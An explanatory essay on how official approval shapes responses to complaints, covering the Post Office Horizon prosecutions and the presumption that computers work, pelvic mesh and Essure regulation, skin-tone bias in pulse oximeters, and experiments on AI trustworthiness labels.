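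A sub-postmaster could face the same obstacle in a civil court. Lee Castleton rang the helpline 91 times about shortfalls at his branch in Bridlington, Yorkshire, in early 2004. The Post Office sued him for about £26,000, and he could not afford a lawyer for the trial. In January 2007 the judge held that Castleton's signed accounts bound him unless he could prove they were wrong. Castleton could not prove it, and the judge concluded that Horizon had been working properly. Castleton had to pay the debt and the Post Office's legal costs of about £321,000, and went bankrupt. Although the ruling depended on the old law of accounts between an agent and a principal rather than the presumption about computers, it also put the burden of proof on the sub-postmaster.

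### Section 69 and the presumption that replaced it

Until 2000, a prosecutor who wanted to rely on a computer document had to satisfy section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), the prosecutor had to show that there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use had made the document inaccurate. They also had to show that the computer had been operating properly at the relevant time, or that any fault had not affected the document's accuracy.

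The Law Commission, the official body that reviews English law, recommended the repeal of section 69 in 1997. It thought the section was burdensome and that most computer errors were either easy to notice or caused by incorrect data entry. Parliament repealed it in 1999. Under the common law (law developed through judges' decisions), courts then presumed that the computer had been operating correctly. If the defendant can show that the software may have been faulty, the prosecutor must prove that it worked.

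In principle, a defendant needs only evidence of a possible fault to rebut the presumption. However, the evidence of faults in Horizon was in Fujitsu's error logs and support records. A defendant could ask the prosecution to disclose them, but a court was more likely to order this if the defendant could explain which fault the records might reveal, and the defendant usually needed the records to find that out. Campaigners in the House of Lords made the same objection in Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill*, saying that the evidence needed for a rebuttal is unlikely to be available to anyone without access to the system. In Parallel Parliament's *All 5 Baroness Levitt contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*, a record of her speeches, Baroness Levitt, the justice minister, accepts that the presumption can be "an enormous obstacle for defendants".

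It is harder to say how many convictions the presumption caused. Besides relying on the presumption, Misra's prosecutors called Jenkins to vouch for the system. Many other defendants pleaded guilty, so no court tested the evidence against them. The presumption may still have influenced those pleas, because a lawyer who could not obtain the logs could do little to defend a client who blamed the computer.

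Section 69 might not have saved the sub-postmasters either. In 1993 the House of Lords, then the highest court, held in *R v Shephard* that a store detective familiar with a shop's tills could give sufficient evidence that they were working. The Post Office could easily have found such a witness. Long after section 69 was repealed, Fujitsu employees were still signing statements, in words close to the section's own, that the system had been operating properly "at all material times". In Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26* (2026), the campaigner Lord Beamish describes a postmistress in Northumberland whom the Post Office prosecuted on computer evidence in 1998, when section 69 was still in force. The letter overturning her conviction arrived in February 2026.

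The same speech describes June Tooby, a postmistress who used Capture, an earlier Post Office accounting program. She represented herself in court and explained why she thought the program was wrong, but according to Beamish the judge dismissed the idea without considering it. A rule about evidence helps only if judges are willing to believe an official system might be wrong.

Some of the harm had causes other than the presumption that Horizon was reliable. The contract gave the Post Office power over sub-postmasters' livelihoods, and its right to prosecute let it threaten them with prison. It would probably have demanded payment even without the legal presumption. Horizon's approved status mattered more once a sub-postmaster tried to persuade somebody outside the company. The prosecution then cited the system's wide use and good reputation as evidence that its figures for a particular branch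 were correct.

### What a good record proves about one balance

Four specialists in software safety, Peter Ladkin, Bev Littlewood, Harold Thimbleby and Martyn Thomas, criticized the reasoning behind the presumption in *The Law Commission presumption concerning the dependability of computer evidence* (2020). They argued that large programs practically always contain errors, and that many of these produce a wrong result only in rare combinations of circumstances. The wrong result can look normal, so the user has no reason to notice it. A computer can therefore work well for years in thousands of places and still produce a false figure in one of them. On this view, it makes little sense to ask whether the computer was "working", because the error was in the program from the start.

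A good record proves little about a disputed balance. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 12,000 branches balance their accounts every month, which makes 144,000 balances a year. If the software creates a false shortfall in one balance in 10,000, it is right 99.99% of the time and most people would call it robust, but it still produces about 14 false shortfalls a year.

Now suppose that theft and undetected human error together cause an unexplained shortfall in three balances in 10,000, or about 43 a year. There would then be about 57 unexplained shortfalls a year, a quarter of them caused by the software. A court that convicted everyone with an unexplained shortfall would convict about 14 people a year over money that had never gone missing. The figure of 99.99% describes all the balances, but the Post Office prosecuted people whose accounts did not balance, and false shortfalls are far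 more common in that group.

The judge's question encouraged the Misra jury to make this mistake. The record of thousands of branches was relevant, but the jury also needed to know how often Horizon created false shortfalls and whether any of its known faults could have affected West Byfleet. Only Fujitsu and the Post Office could have supplied that information. The record was also suspect, because when a sub-postmaster paid a false shortfall, the accounts looked as if Horizon had been right.

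Still, there is a good case for presuming that some machines work. Levitt points out that criminal courts receive text messages, emails, vehicle records and medical notes every day. If the prosecution always had to prove that every phone and database had been working, trials could stall over faults that nobody seriously suspected. Ministers in successive governments have given the same reason. In a debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament, Baroness Kidron, who has campaigned for reform, replies that if computer evidence is so pervasive, it is even more important that it not be "above the law".

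The Ministry of Justice has suggested limiting any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's balances, and leaving out material that a device merely captures, such as photographs and messages. It would treat breathalyser readouts as captured material, although a breathalyser calculates its result from a measurement. A better reason to treat breathalysers differently is that the machines police use for evidence need government type approval and check their own calibration each time somebody gives a sample. That check gives a court evidence about the particular reading. Horizon's balances had no comparable check that was independent of the system's own data.

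Ladkin and the other three joined a wider group that proposed a way to avoid a full technical investigation in every case. *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2021) proposes that a party relying on a computer first disclose its known errors, how its owners manage and correct them, and who can alter its data. The party would have to prove that the relevant output was reliable only if that material raised doubts. Well-run organisations keep such records anyway, and Fujitsu already had many of them, so the first step would have made a large difference to Misra. It would do less against an owner who conceals the records or keeps none.

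### How the complaints came together

Alan Bates ran a post office in Llandudno, Wales. He refused to accept Horizon's unexplained shortfalls as his debt, and the Post Office ended his contract in 2003. In May 2009 the magazine Computer Weekly published the stories of seven sub-postmasters, including Bates and Castleton. That November, Bates and others founded the Justice for Subpostmasters Alliance. For the first time, people who had each been told that no one else was having problems could compare their experiences, as the hospital physicists had done with the Therac-25. The physicists had an ally in the FDA, but no regulator had power over Horizon. The sub-postmasters needed help from MPs, and eventually a lawsuit, to get the technical records.

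Under pressure from MPs, the Post Office hired Second Sight, a firm of forensic accountants, in 2012. The firm's interim report the next year disclosed two bugs that had affected 76 branches. A barrister, Simon Clarke, then advised the Post Office that Jenkins had known of bugs and failed to mention them in his evidence, and that this put the company in breach of its duties as a prosecutor. Jenkins later told the inquiry that nobody had properly explained to him what an expert witness had to disclose. The Post Office largely stopped prosecuting people over Horizon shortfalls, but it did not tell Misra about Clarke's advice, which became public only in 2020.

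In *Bates v Post Office*, 555 claimants sued together, which made it possible to fund a case that no single sub-postmaster could have paid for and to obtain documents that no criminal defendant had seen. The Post Office at first resisted disclosing the known error log. Lord Beamish said in the *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (Parallel Parliament, 2026) that the company spent more than £100 million of public money defending itself.

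In March 2019, in the first of his two main judgments that year, Mr Justice Fraser ruled on the contracts. He held that the Post Office had to act in good faith towards sub-postmasters and, under the older contract, had to prove that they were responsible for a loss. He also held that signing a branch's accounts did not mean accepting a shortfall that the sub-postmaster had disputed by telephone, which removed the argument that had ruined Castleton.

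In December Fraser ruled on 29 alleged bugs in the software and found that Horizon had produced false shortfalls on many occasions. He called the original version, which branches used until 2010, "not remotely robust" and found that its successor also had serious faults for years. Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts from a distance without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had long denied. Fraser compared the Post Office's insistence that Horizon was reliable to maintaining that the earth is flat. The Post Office had agreed a few days earlier to settle the case for £57.75 million, but legal and funding costs took most of the money.

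The High Court judgment did not overturn any criminal convictions, but in April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39, including Misra's and Hamilton's. It found that the Post Office had treated a shortfall on an unreliable system as a certain loss, and had proceeded as though the accused had to prove that there was no loss. Quashing hundreds more convictions took an Act of Parliament in 2024, which came 15 years after the first article and followed a television drama that aroused public anger.

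The inquiry published the first volume of its final report in July 2025, after 226 days of hearings. Williams found that a number of senior and less senior Post Office employees knew, or at least should have known, that the original version of Horizon could make errors. Throughout its use, he wrote, the company "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". This finding makes it harder to explain the Post Office's conduct as honest trust in an approved system. Some staff probably did trust Horizon, and those further from the technical work had more reason to. But those who knew about the errors had a reason to protect the system's reputation against new complaints.

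Volume 1 deals mainly with compensation and the effects on victims. The rest of the report, which will cover who knew what and how the Post Office handled prosecutions, is late. The journalist Nick Wallis explains in Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* (2026) that the inquiry must first let the people it criticises respond, a process due to run until at least the end of August 2026. On 1 December, NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News* still listed no news that the final report had been published, though it did list news that the police were focusing on 15 suspects. The police have been waiting for the final report before recommending any charges.

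Capture users are further behind. The government has agreed to compensate them, but Beamish told the Lords in March 2026 that the Post Office was opposing the first appeal against a Capture conviction. By mid-November a third such conviction was on its way to the appeal court, according to a headline on NewsNow.

### The unfinished reform of computer evidence

The Ministry of Justice called for evidence on the presumption from January to April 2025. Some responses opposed simply restoring section 69. The *Probable Futures submission in response to call for evidence* calls both section 69 and the presumption outdated, because police and prosecutors increasingly use AI systems whose outputs are probabilistic. A face-matching program can work exactly as designed and still identify the wrong person, so proof that it was working properly would do little to establish that the match was correct.

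By February 2026 the government had still not announced a decision. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed restoring section 69 through the Victims and Courts Bill. In the debate, recorded in Parallel Parliament, she argued that the presumption had in effect reversed the criminal burden of proof in some cases. Levitt replied that section 69 would now cover too much, but said she could see a "very different case" for acting where a conviction rests solely or mainly on computer evidence.

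Chakrabarti returned in March with a narrower amendment. It would have abolished the presumption but let a court admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. This largely answers the fear of a standstill, since an ordinary text message would be admitted without argument. A defendant who disputed a system like Horizon could make the prosecution justify relying on it. The amendment would also have required court rules to provide a reasonable opportunity for such a challenge, but it did not say how much access to the system a defendant should have.

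The Conservative front bench supported the change. Lord Arbuthnot, another long-standing campaigner, read out comparisons that Levitt had sent him. French law requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered. German courts can rely on a system's output only if the system has passed formal tests, and Indian law sets a strict procedure for authenticating such evidence. Arbuthnot observed, in the debate that Parallel Parliament reproduces, that the criminal courts in those countries still function. Levitt preferred, and promised, to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal cases run. Chakrabarti therefore withdrew the amendment, and the presumption remained in force.

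The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, considered a draft soon afterwards. The minutes, *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* (2026), record that members discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer had worked correctly. They approved draft amendments for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debate. The draft is meant to promote compliance with two existing sections of the Criminal Justice Act 2003. One covers business records, and the other requires proof that information supplied by a person was accurate where a machine's statement depends on it.

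Neither section requires proof that the software handled the information correctly. A sub-postmaster could enter every sale accurately and still see a false shortfall, so rules that only enforced these two sections would not solve the central problem of the Horizon cases. Such rules could still help if they made prosecutors identify computer evidence early and explain where it came from, which would give the defence a better basis for requesting error logs. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee did not discuss computer evidence at its next meeting, in June 2026, and the amendments it signed there left the rules on hearsay evidence unchanged.

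## Medical implants and pulse oximeters: complaints about approved devices

Unlike Horizon, most medical devices that can do serious harm are reviewed by a regulator, or an organisation acting for one, before doctors use them. A patient who says a device is hurting her therefore contradicts an official finding as well as her doctor. How much that finding should count against her depends on what the reviewers examined, and for some widely used implants they examined very little.

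### How vaginal mesh inherited its approval

Surgeons use pelvic mesh, a net usually made of plastic, to hold up organs that have slipped out of place. They also place it as a narrow sling under the urethra to treat stress incontinence, in which urine leaks when a woman coughs or runs. Many women had good results, but an unknown number developed chronic pain, infections or damaged organs, sometimes years later. Removal is difficult because tissue grows through the mesh.

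The slings' approval history began with Mersilene, a polyester hernia mesh sold in the United States before federal device regulation started in 1976. In November 1996 the FDA cleared the first commercial sling kit for incontinence, Boston Scientific's ProteGen, with Mersilene as its predicate, the existing device used for comparison. *Recent advances in pelvic floor repair* reports that Mersilene had no record of testing in the pelvic floor. Boston Scientific recalled ProteGen in 1999 because erosion through tissue and reopened wounds were more common than expected.

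By then Ethicon, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, had begun selling its tension-free vaginal tape (TVT) in the UK. The tape went on sale there in 1998, and its European certification rested partly on equivalence to ProteGen. The Independent Medicines and Medical Devices Safety Review's *First Do No Harm* (2020), usually called the Cumberlege review after its chair, found that ProteGen had never carried a CE mark or been on sale in the EU. The two slings were also made of different plastics. When Boston Scientific recalled ProteGen, no rule required anyone to reassess TVT. Ethicon later certified another sling, the TVT-O, as equivalent to TVT, although surgeons insert it by a different route.

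TVT may have been safe despite the ProteGen recall, since the change of material may have removed the fault. But either TVT was similar enough to ProteGen that the recall was a reason to re-examine TVT, or the claim of equivalence behind TVT's approval had been weak from the start.

Such chains are common. Zargar and Carr (2018), in *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes*, traced the predicates of the 77 surgical meshes of all kinds that the FDA cleared from 2013 to 2015, going back as far as the public records allowed. They found 400 earlier devices, 97% of which descended from six meshes on sale before 1976. Twelve of the 74 new meshes with a recorded ancestry descended from products that their makers had recalled for flaws in design or materials. Eleven meshes in the network had more than 100 descendants each, and the FDA's public files contained no clinical data for any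 of those eleven.

There is some evidence that basing a new mesh on a recalled one is a bad sign, though it does not prove that the new mesh is flawed. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* (2025) reports that 4.3% of devices cleared by the 510(k) route relied on a predicate with an ongoing recall, and that devices with recalled predicates were more likely to be recalled themselves.

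In October 1999 the Safety and Efficacy Register of New Interventional Procedures (SERNIP), a voluntary body under Britain's medical royal colleges, advised surgeons to use TVT only in research. Ethicon challenged the advice, and three months later SERNIP reclassified TVT as safe to use, based on conference abstracts. NICE, which advises the National Health Service (NHS) on treatments, replaced SERNIP that April and did not review the decision. By 2001 TVT was the most common operation for stress incontinence in the UK.

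### Women whose doctors did not believe them

The Cumberlege review spent two years examining pelvic mesh and two medicines, and met more than 700 people, most of them women. Those with mesh described pain like razors inside their bodies. They said that doctors had told them "it's all in your head" or blamed the menopause. One woman said that when she asked her surgeon whether her sling was causing her symptoms, he screamed that he fitted hundreds every year and that she was the only patient he had seen complaining. Horizon helpline staff had similarly told sub-postmasters that they were the only ones reporting problems.

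The surgeon may have been telling the truth about his own experience. Suppose a surgeon has fitted 300 slings and 15 of the women have serious complications. If only one in ten of them returns to that surgeon, because the symptoms appear years later or she no longer trusts the surgeon, the surgeon will see one or two. A complication rate of 5% would then look like less than 1%.

Published research did not correct this impression. According to the review, studies tended to follow women only briefly and to ask about surgical outcomes, such as whether the leaking had stopped. Women said that researchers had not asked about pain or sex. Doctors who read these studies had little reason to suspect the mesh, so they attributed the symptoms to something else, and awareness of mesh complications stayed low. Manufacturers' reports left a similar gap. Manufacturers had to report sufficiently serious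 incidents that they linked to the device's performance, and they had some freedom to decide whether a woman's pain qualified.

The review's evidence cannot show how often doctors dismissed such complaints, because the review sought out people who had suffered and heard from few women whose operations had succeeded. But women across the UK independently described these dismissals, which shows that they were not limited to a few bad surgeons.

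Attitudes to women explain much of this. A former GP who had mesh complications herself told the review that her colleagues had a "huge unconscious negative bias" towards middle-aged women in chronic pain. Michael Mansfield, one of Britain's best-known barristers, went with his partner to see a consultant about her mesh. The consultant dismissed her symptoms, and Mansfield was too shocked to challenge this. He wondered whether the expert knew something they didn't. Both accounts point to prejudice and professional authority, and neither mentions the device's certificate.

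The surgeon who fitted hundreds of slings did not appeal to the CE mark either. In 2004 the British Association of Urological Surgeons had warned its members that the mark meant only that a product was "fit for purpose", and that a device could obtain it without any clinical data. According to a retired GP who gave evidence, many GPs would not have recognised a piece of mesh. Some women did not know that they had one, and a GP who was also unaware of the implant could not have been deferring to its approval.

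The review heard similar stories about its two medicines, the epilepsy drug valproate and hormone pregnancy tests, so the problem went well beyond the European system for certifying devices. However, doctors had also offered women these medicines as accepted treatments. The comparison therefore cannot rule out a more general trust in whatever the health service provides as an explanation.

Official endorsement probably did more harm after the mesh was on sale. In 2014 the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK's device regulator, concluded that the benefits of incontinence mesh outweighed the risks, and NICE agreed. According to the review, the data behind these assessments did not cover harms such as pain and sexual dysfunction. Women were reporting these problems, yet a doctor could reasonably read the assessments as evidence against their complaints.

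NHS England paused most incontinence mesh operations in July 2018 on the review's recommendation. The review had only testimony that had been available to the health service for years, and no new data. It also recommended an independent Patient Safety Commissioner, an office that now exists, and payments for those harmed, which remain in dispute. In *Government’s long-awaited response on redress a missed opportunity* (2026), published on 3 December, the Commissioner, Henrietta Hughes, criticised the government's reply on redress for mesh and valproate.

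The FDA acted earlier on mesh for prolapse, a larger implant than the incontinence sling. *The Role of Vaginal Mesh Procedures in Pelvic Organ Prolapse Surgery* describes how companies developed an estimated 100 synthetic products with little evidence to support them, while reports of injuries rose. The agency issued a warning in 2008 and a stronger one in 2011, which said serious complications were "NOT rare". Vaginal mesh for prolapse had been sold for years on the basis of comparison with earlier products, but in 2016 the FDA moved it into the high-risk class, which requires premarket approval. The remaining manufacturers could not show reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, and in April 2019 the FDA ordered them to stop selling it.

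### Essure: complaints about a device that passed the stricter test

Essure was a sterilisation implant, a small metal coil that a doctor inserted through the womb into each fallopian tube. Fibres in the coil caused inflammation, and scar tissue closed the tube in about 12 weeks. The FDA gave Essure premarket approval in November 2002, after scrutiny that mesh had not received. But the trials behind the approval had no comparison group, so it was hard to tell from them whether the coils caused problems such as pelvic pain, which many women have anyway.

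Essure needed no incision or general anaesthetic. Chene (2024), in *Is there a future for hysteroscopic sterilisation?*, writes that supporters expected such methods to eventually replace keyhole sterilisation. According to *Safety reporting of Essure medical device*, doctors worldwide had carried out more than 750,000 Essure procedures by 2013. Women reported persistent pain, heavy bleeding, coils that had pierced the womb or moved into the abdomen, and unplanned pregnancies. Some also had headaches, fatigue or allergic reactions, which a doctor could easily put down to another cause.

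As with the Therac-25 and Horizon, the people affected made progress once they found one another. Thousands of women joined a Facebook group about Essure and encouraged each other to report their injuries. The FDA received more than 8,000 complaints between 2002 and 2016, according to *Long-term patient satisfaction and removal rate after essure sterilization*, and most of them came after 2013. Such a surge can result from organising as much as from device failures, so the count alone is a poor measure of the rate of harm.

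Follow-up studies partly supported both sides. Câmara, de Castro Coelho and colleagues (2017), in *Essure® present controversies and 5 years’ learned lessons*, reviewed 274 women at one Portuguese hospital. Fewer than 1% needed a second operation, and 98% would have recommended the method. A much larger comparison of women in New York State, published by Mao and colleagues in the BMJ in 2015, found that 2.4% of those who had Essure needed another operation within a year, against 0.2% of those who had keyhole sterilisation.

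These results are compatible. A gynaecologist's satisfied patients were weak evidence against a particular complaint, just as Horizon's good record across thousands of branches was, because a problem in only 1% of 750,000 procedures would still occur 7,500 times. *Essure Surgical Removal and Subsequent Resolution of Chronic Pelvic Pain* describes a patient whose pain went away after surgeons took the coils out. One case cannot prove the coils caused the pain, but it suggests removal was worth considering.

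The FDA held a public hearing in 2015 and in 2016 ordered the manufacturer, Bayer, to study Essure further and add a prominent warning. US sales then fell by about 70%. In April 2018 the agency restricted sales to doctors who agreed to review a checklist of the risks with each patient. In July, Bayer announced that it would stop selling the device in the United States at the end of the year. Bayer described this as a business decision, and the FDA had not withdrawn its approval.

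Premarket approval did not stop these women from being heard, and it gave them an agency that could order studies and warnings. The prominent warning still took 14 years, partly because the original trials were too weak to give the women a reliable figure to set against their doctors' experience.

### Why approval can block a lawsuit

A manufacturer cannot easily ignore a complaint brought as a lawsuit, because a court can make the company hand over internal documents and answer questions under oath. But in the United States, a patient injured by a device can bring fewer claims if the FDA examined it thoroughly than if the FDA only compared it with an earlier product.

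The 1976 law on medical devices bars states from imposing safety requirements on a device that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal requirements. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the law did not bar a patient's claims over a failed pacemaker wire that had 510(k) clearance. Clearance had established only that the wire was equivalent to earlier products, so the FDA had set no specific safety requirement for the patient's claims to contradict.

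In *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008), the US Supreme Court reached the opposite result for premarket approval. Charles Riegel's doctor was widening a blocked artery with a balloon catheter when the catheter burst. The label advised against using it in arteries like his, and the doctor had inflated it beyond its rated pressure, so a jury might well have blamed the doctor. But the Riegels' claims about the catheter's design and label never reached a jury. The Court held, by eight votes to one, that premarket approval does impose requirements, because the manufacturer must make the device almost exactly as the FDA approved it. A state court that found the approved design unsafe would in effect be adding another requirement.

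The decision bars claims that an approved device had a defective design or an inadequate label. It also bars several others listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc*, such as negligent testing. Patients can still sue if the manufacturer broke FDA rules, for example by departing from the approved design. The bar covers few devices, but they include the ones patients' lives most depend on. In 2005 the FDA cleared 3,148 devices by the 510(k) route and gave premarket approval to 32.

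Justice Scalia, who wrote the majority opinion, defended the bar by comparing what regulators and juries see. The FDA spends an average of 1,200 hours on an application and weighs a device's dangers against the lives it may save. Because children with failing hearts had few alternatives, it once allowed a heart pump for them although fewer than half of those who used it survived. A jury, Scalia wrote, "sees only the cost of a more dangerous design", since the patients who benefited are not in court. If juries in 50 states could each punish that design, manufacturers might withdraw a device that does more good than harm.

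Justice Ginsburg, the only dissenter, answered by quoting the FDA's own former chief counsel, who had written that even the most thorough regulation may fail to identify a problem. She pointed out that drug companies had long faced lawsuits over approved drugs, even though the approval process for drugs was at least as rigorous as the one for devices. As a less drastic way to respect the FDA's judgement, she proposed letting manufacturers present the approval to the jury as evidence that they had taken care.

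The mesh litigation revealed how much the manufacturer, Ethicon, knew about the risks, which surgeons and the women they treated could not have learned from the product's certificate. In a 2019 Australian case, Ethicon's expert witness conceded that the company had known from the start that its devices could cause chronic, even "life-altering", pain. The instructions for TVT did not warn of lasting pain during sex until 2015.

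Scalia's argument is strongest for dangers that the FDA weighed before approval. It is much weaker for dangers that emerged later, or that nobody reported to the agency, because there is no expert judgement for a jury to overrule. Ginsburg noted that *Riegel* had not settled what happens when evidence of a defect emerges only after approval. A bar on lawsuits that covered only the risks the FDA had considered would keep most of the benefit Scalia wanted, though courts would have to work out what the agency knew.

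The two decisions affected the women's cases. More than 100,000 women sued mesh manufacturers in the US federal courts. In some trials, the judge barred the manufacturers from telling the jury that the FDA had cleared their product, because clearance was weak evidence of safety and might mislead the jurors. An appeal court upheld that approach in 2016. Women who sued over Essure lost many of their claims because the device had premarket approval, and had to argue instead that the manufacturer had broken federal rules, for instance by failing to report injuries to the FDA. Enough of these claims survived to put pressure on Bayer, which agreed in 2020 to pay about $1.6 billion to settle most of nearly 39,000 claims without admitting fault.

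### Pulse oximeters and an error that patients cannot feel

A pulse oximeter clips on to a finger and shines red and infrared light through it. It estimates oxygen saturation, the percentage of haemoglobin carrying oxygen, from the light that the blood absorbs. Skin pigment also absorbs light and can make the reading too high. A patient cannot detect this error, and a reassuring reading may lead a nurse to discount the patient's complaint of breathlessness.

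In a study published in 1990, Amal Jubran and Martin Tobin compared pulse oximeters with blood tests in patients on ventilators. They found that a reading of 92% reliably indicated enough oxygen in white patients but often did not in Black patients. Readings were wrong by more than four percentage points in 27% of comparisons for Black patients and 11% for white patients. Laboratory studies in the 2000s also found errors in people with dark skin. In 2013 the FDA recommended that manufacturers test oximeters on at least two people with dark skin, or 15% of the participants if that was more.

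Little changed in hospitals until the Covid-19 pandemic, when doctors relied on oximeters to decide who needed oxygen or a bed. In December 2020 Michael Sjoding and colleagues at the University of Michigan reported on thousands of oximeter readings taken within minutes of an arterial blood test. When the oximeter showed 92% to 96%, which would reassure most doctors, the blood test showed a true saturation below 88% in 11.7% of the readings for Black patients and 3.6% of those for white patients. *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case on the subject, warns that a hospital may send a Black patient home because of such a reading.

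*Race, oxygen exposure, and retinopathy of prematurity* (2026) cites research on adults hospitalised with Covid-19. Pulse oximeters missed low blood oxygen more often in Black patients, and these missed cases were associated with delayed oxygen therapy. Among patients whose need for treatment staff recognised, Black patients waited a median of one hour longer than white patients.

Attitudes to women's pain cannot explain why the 1990 finding had so little effect. Racial inequality in medicine and research probably played a part, and so did the fact that no patient could report the error. The standard for clearance also contributed. Oximeters reach the US market by the 510(k) route, but an FDA paper notes that manufacturers also test them on people to confirm their accuracy. The usual measure is the root-mean-square error, written A_RMS, which combines the average error (the bias) with the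 scatter of the readings around it:

A_RMS = √(bias² + scatter²)

The FDA's 2013 guidance accepted an A_RMS of up to 3 percentage points for an ordinary finger device. Suppose an oximeter has a scatter of 2.5 points in everyone, no bias in light skin, and an upward bias of 1.5 points in dark skin. Its A_RMS is 2.5 for light skin and about 2.9 for dark skin, so it passes for both groups. For patients whose true saturation is 87%, it shows 92% or more only if it reads at least 5 points too high. If the errors follow a normal distribution, this happens to about 2.3% of those with light skin and 8.1% of those with dark skin. An oximeter that meets the standard for both groups can therefore miss dangerously low oxygen three and a half times as often in patients with dark skin.

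*The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (2026) found the same pattern in five models that the NHS had supplied to Covid patients for use at home. All five gave higher readings for darker skin at the same true saturation. The differences were small and barely affected overall accuracy, but the oximeters missed low oxygen much more often in patients with darker skin. They also gave those patients fewer false alarms.

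In this case the approval standard helped hide the fault, although nobody seems to have cited clearance as a reason to reject Jubran and Tobin's finding. A patient at home who doubts a reading can't order an arterial blood test to check it, as a hospital doctor can.

The FDA has so far responded with advice. It warned about the problem in 2021, and panels of outside experts discussed it in November 2022 and February 2024, according to PRIA, a service that tracks federal rules. In January 2025 the agency published draft guidance, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025). In it, the agency asks manufacturers to test more people and, as the regulatory affairs society RAPS reports, to classify participants' skin on the ten-shade Monk Skin Tone scale and also measure it objectively. Manufacturers of oximeters that perform comparably across skin tones could say so prominently on the label,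 and the FDA intends to review such label changes within 30 days if the device itself has not changed.

The FDA guidance was still a draft in April 2026, and even a final version would not bind manufacturers. It also would not cover oximeters sold for sport or general wellness. The FDA does not review those before sale, according to Healthcare IT News' *FDA updates guidance on pulse ox devices used in healthcare*. In a commentary summarised in Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*, Michael Lipnick and colleagues call the draft a great step forward but warn that it could have unintended harmful effects unless the FDA refines it.

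Experience with the 2013 recommendation suggests that voluntary advice works slowly. The trade magazine Sleep Review reports on a study that searched the FDA's clearance summaries for 17 terms about race, ethnicity or skin colour. Only 25% of the summaries since 2016 contained any of them, up from 4.1% before the recommendation. Some manufacturers may have tested people with dark skin without mentioning it in the summary, but a hospital choosing an oximeter could not have told which ones.

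## Experiments on how approval labels change trust and checking

Researchers can test the effect of a certificate on a small scale by describing the same system to two groups of people and telling only one group that it is certified. Nobody can make this comparison for the Horizon prosecutions, which can't be rerun without the system's approved status. Several teams have run these experiments on AI systems since 2023, and most found that a certification label makes people say they trust a system more. The experiments provide much less evidence on whether people check a certified system or complain about it, which matters more in a hospital or a cockpit.

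### How much a label raises trust

In *Beyond Black Boxes* (2026), de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues asked people to imagine applying for a job at a company that used a fictional AI system called MyJob to decide whom to interview. Participants read only a short description of the system. Some also saw a "trustworthy AI" label with an explanation of its meaning. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, the system's competence, its goodwill and integrity, and their own intention to use such systems.

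The first two experiments recruited mostly young people living in Germany. The second added a more detailed label listing seven guidelines for trustworthy AI. The third matched its sample to the UK population by age, gender and ethnicity, and added imaginary systems for university admissions, music and television series.

*Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023) surveyed 302 people in Switzerland. Each chose one high-stakes use of AI, such as medical diagnosis, and one low-stakes use, such as route planning, and rated their trust in both from 0 to 100. They then learned about a real Swiss label for digital services and rated the same two uses again, assuming the AI had earned the label.

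| Experiment | Participants | Label | Rise in trust | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scharowski et al., high stakes | 302 | Swiss label | 9.1 points out of 100 | 9% |
| Scharowski et al., low stakes | 302 | Swiss label | 6.6 points out of 100 | 7% |
| de Almeida and colleagues, first | 128 | Simple | 0.95 on a 1–7 scale | 16% |
| de Almeida and colleagues, second | 232 | Simple | 2.06 on a 1–7 scale | 34% |
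| de Almeida and colleagues, second | 232 | Detailed | 2.63 on a 1–7 scale | 44% |
| de Almeida and colleagues, third | 846 | Detailed | 0.79 on a 1–7 scale | 13% |

The figures from *Beyond Black Boxes* are for trust in the system's competence. The effect is consistent in direction but varies in size. The same simple label had twice the effect in the second experiment as in the first, although both used the same imaginary system and recruitment method. The third experiment is probably the best guide to the general public, and even its detailed label had a smaller effect than the simple label did in the first.

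The Swiss survey had no control group, and participants gave ratings before and after reading about a quality label, so they could easily guess how their answers were expected to change. The foundation that owns the label also partly funded the survey, though it took no part in the design or analysis. The MyJob experiments avoided the first problem by showing each person only one version. But participants who read that experts have verified a system, and know nothing else about it, have good reason to rate it more highly, so much of the effect may show only that they understood the label.

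Some of this trust went further than the label justified. The researchers had expected a certificate to raise belief in a system's competence more than belief in its goodwill, which they measured with statements such as "MyJob cares about my well-being". In the third experiment, ratings of goodwill and integrity rose by 0.94, at least as much as ratings of competence, although a panel of experts can hardly establish that software cares about its users by checking it against certain criteria. Scharowski et al. found a similar gap when they interviewed 12 people about the Swiss label. Only two thought that its "fair user interaction" criterion covered what they had expected from the name. Some warned that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust".

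*The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026) tested a label that could also warn people. A hundred adults in Germany and Austria looked at pictures of imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants, some with a traffic-light label showing low, intermediate or high trustworthiness. Participants knew that the colour showed how well a product met seven European criteria, but Pfeuffer deliberately gave no thresholds and paired labels with products at random. Trust still rose from red to yellow to green. The Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit an effect versus no effect, was above 10²³¹. That leaves almost no doubt that the label had an effect, but it does not measure the effect's size.

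Participants who rated their own knowledge of AI highly reacted more strongly to the colours, trusting green products more and red ones less. Knowing about AI therefore did not make people rely less on the label. However, the pictures gave them little other information, whereas a nurse or pilot who can watch the machine at work has far more evidence.

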